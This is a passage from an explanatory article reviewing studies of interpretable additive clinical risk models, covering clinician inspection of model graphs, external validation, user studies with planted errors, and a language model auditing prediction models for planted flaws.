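However, the team reported that most graphs had some fault and that it was hard to decide which were bad enough to remove. Members tended to invent explanations for curves without clear evidence. When they did not understand a curve, they were more inclined to trust that the algorithm had found something real. Hegselmann and colleagues expect another team would have made different choices, which fits the lack of agreement in the 2020 study.

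Inspection raised the AUROC from 0.646 to 0.680, which the paper presents as a sign that the model will generalise better. But the 80 curves alone had scored 0.681 before the researchers added the heat maps, so the improvement probably came from removing the heat maps. Comparing the models with and without heat maps on held-out patients could have suggested this without any clinicians. Removing the 13 curves made little difference to accuracy. The AUROC is not evidence that removing them protects patients, although the clotting example shows that it may.

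### The external validation

The researchers then took 19,108 stays from MIMIC-IV, where they could reconstruct 41 of the 42 variables that the inspected model used. The EBM scored slightly below boosted trees on both AUROC (0.760 against 0.772) and the area under the precision-recall curve (0.221 against 0.232), but both gaps are within the variation between runs.

Because the researchers retrained both models on the American data, these results support the method but don't show how well the clinician-approved Münster curves would predict outcomes elsewhere. A stricter external validation would apply those 67 curves unchanged to the new patients.

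### Developers and planted errors

Nobody knows how many faults the Münster team missed, because there was no list of correct answers. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by planting errors. Their participants were data scientists, not clinicians, and the data were US census records used to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000.

The researchers first observed 11 people at a large technology company. Six used InterpretML's GAM, and five used SHAP graphs of boosted trees. To create one of the errors, the researchers changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average, which put a spike in the age graph. This is the same kind of fault as the dip at 332 in the MIMIC-II oxygen data. Four of the 11 participants noticed the error. Three noticed that two education features contained the same information, and one noticed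 that a job category appeared under several names. On average, the participants rated their confidence in understanding the graphs at 5.6 out of 7. One GAM user said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense".

In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, those with the GAM read the graphs more accurately and with less mental effort than those with SHAP. For about half of the participants, the researchers had scrambled the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, especially if they were using the GAM, but rated it just as ready for use as the others did. Across both tools, only 2% could accurately explain the score axis on a single feature's graph, and nearly half did not understand it at all. Caruana and other InterpretML developers co-authored the study,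 so these criticisms come partly from the GAM's own proponents.

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, compared using such tools with using none. Again using the census data, they randomly assigned 119 machine learning practitioners to five groups and asked them five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model.

| Tool | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
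| None | 59% | 19.7 minutes |
| EBM graphs | 44% | 3.9 minutes |
| SHAP graphs | 42% | 4.6 minutes |
| Interactive dashboard with an EBM | 41% | 3.3 minutes |
| Interactive tool with SHAP | 42% | 4.6 minutes |

The researchers' explanation is that people with ready-made graphs settled for an answer that looked good enough. This mistake was easy to make because each question had a wrong answer that looked right at a glance. The group without a tool could also ask for hints, some of which led to similar graphs, and they used about twice as many hints as the EBM group. So the experiment suggests that people think harder when they have to find or make the graphs themselves, but it does not show that the graphs lack the necessary information.

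How a hospital organises an inspection seems to matter as much as the graphs do. The Münster team had a list of faults to look for and discussed each graph for about three minutes, whereas the practitioners with EBM graphs spent less than four minutes on all five questions.

### Whether people decide better

Someone can understand a model and still use its predictions badly. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 laypeople estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear regression, the simplest additive model. Some participants saw the model's weights as a list, not as graphs, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight features, but everyone who had a model saw the same predictions for the same apartments.

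Seeing the weights of the two-feature model helped participants understand it, since those who saw them were the best at guessing its predictions, but it did not help them use the model better. The model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments, yet those who saw its two weights followed it no more closely than those given an eight-feature black box.

The experiments also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its predicted price was far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's weights corrected this prediction less than people who could not. An additive risk model without pairwise terms can make the same kind of mistake, for example with the two drugs that are dangerous only in combination.

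In the third experiment, participants gave their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who could see the weights then corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note in the fourth experiment pointed out which apartments were unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. The researchers think the extra detail had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms.

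Doctors know much more about patients than most people know about apartment prices, so they might notice an unusual case without help, but they also have less time. A hospital could easily try asking for the doctor's own estimate first and flagging patients who resemble few in the training data.

### Language models as readers

A language model can review far more graphs than a doctor has time for, which would be useful for additive models with thousands of terms. Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) report in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* that language models can describe, interpret and debug GAMs. Their free software, TalkToEBM, lets users ask a language model about an EBM's graphs.

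In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) ran a stricter test with planted flaws. They trained EBMs, logistic regressions, boosted trees and neural networks on data from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients, and put one flaw into each of 24 copies. Some copies underestimated the log-odds of a subgroup by 1, which turns a risk of 20% into about 8%. Others had an abrupt step in risk or reversed the effect of a known risk factor, making a dangerous condition appear protective, as asthma does in the pneumonia model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times, using only the predictions it got for patients it had made up, without seeing any graphs.

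GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, including all 18 audits of flawed EBMs. All three failures were on the same logistic regression, which had the weakest of the reversed effects. GPT-6 Astra did much better than the data scientists who looked for errors in the census data, but its task was easier because the flaws were mostly large and the instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for. A short program that checked for those three kinds detected all 24 flaws.

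False alarms were the main weakness. Audits of EBMs listed an average of 22.5 problems each, compared with 1.5 for logistic regression, mostly because an EBM's curves are made of steps. Across all models, 60% of the checkable reports failed a test Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described real steps that were too small to count, but 15% of the checkable reports described something that was not found in the model. The planted flaw was almost always first on the list, but 21 of the 24 audits of models without a planted flaw also listed problems, so a high position is only a reason to look at a report first.

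GPT-6 Astra was much less reliable at making medical discoveries. It listed 601 unexpected relationships in the unaltered models, and 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features. Most of what it reported was noise that the models had learned. A clinician who asks a language model to explain a surprising curve should check the answer against data from new patients before believing it.

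The results also weaken the argument that developers need glass-box models to find a model's faults. GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in all 18 audits of flawed neural networks, without access to their weights. If this holds for flaws that nobody has announced, developers will be able to find many serious faults in a black box too. An EBM would still make the reports easier to verify, since a person can look at the exact curve instead of running more queries.

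### What happens to patients

Mesinovic and Zhu recommend several levels of testing for explainable clinical models. At a minimum, experts should review the model, and it should agree with medical knowledge. Researchers should then measure its effect on doctors' decisions, and after that its use in practice and patient outcomes. Experts have reviewed the Münster readmission model, but Hegselmann and colleagues did not test whether it changed discharge decisions. None of these user studies reports patient outcomes, so they provide no evidence that seeing an additive model's curves makes patients better off.

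Outcomes might not improve even if doctors read every curve correctly. At a threshold that catches half of the patients who will return or die, about eight of every nine patients the readmission model flags are false alarms. Hegselmann and colleagues add that doctors can prevent only a few readmissions, and that a ward may have no free bed for keeping a patient longer.

A trial modeled on the apartment experiments could separate the value of the curves from that of the predictions. All the doctors would get predictions from the same EBM, but only half would see its curves. Researchers could then compare how often each group overruled the model when it was wrong, and how many of their patients died or had to return to intensive care.
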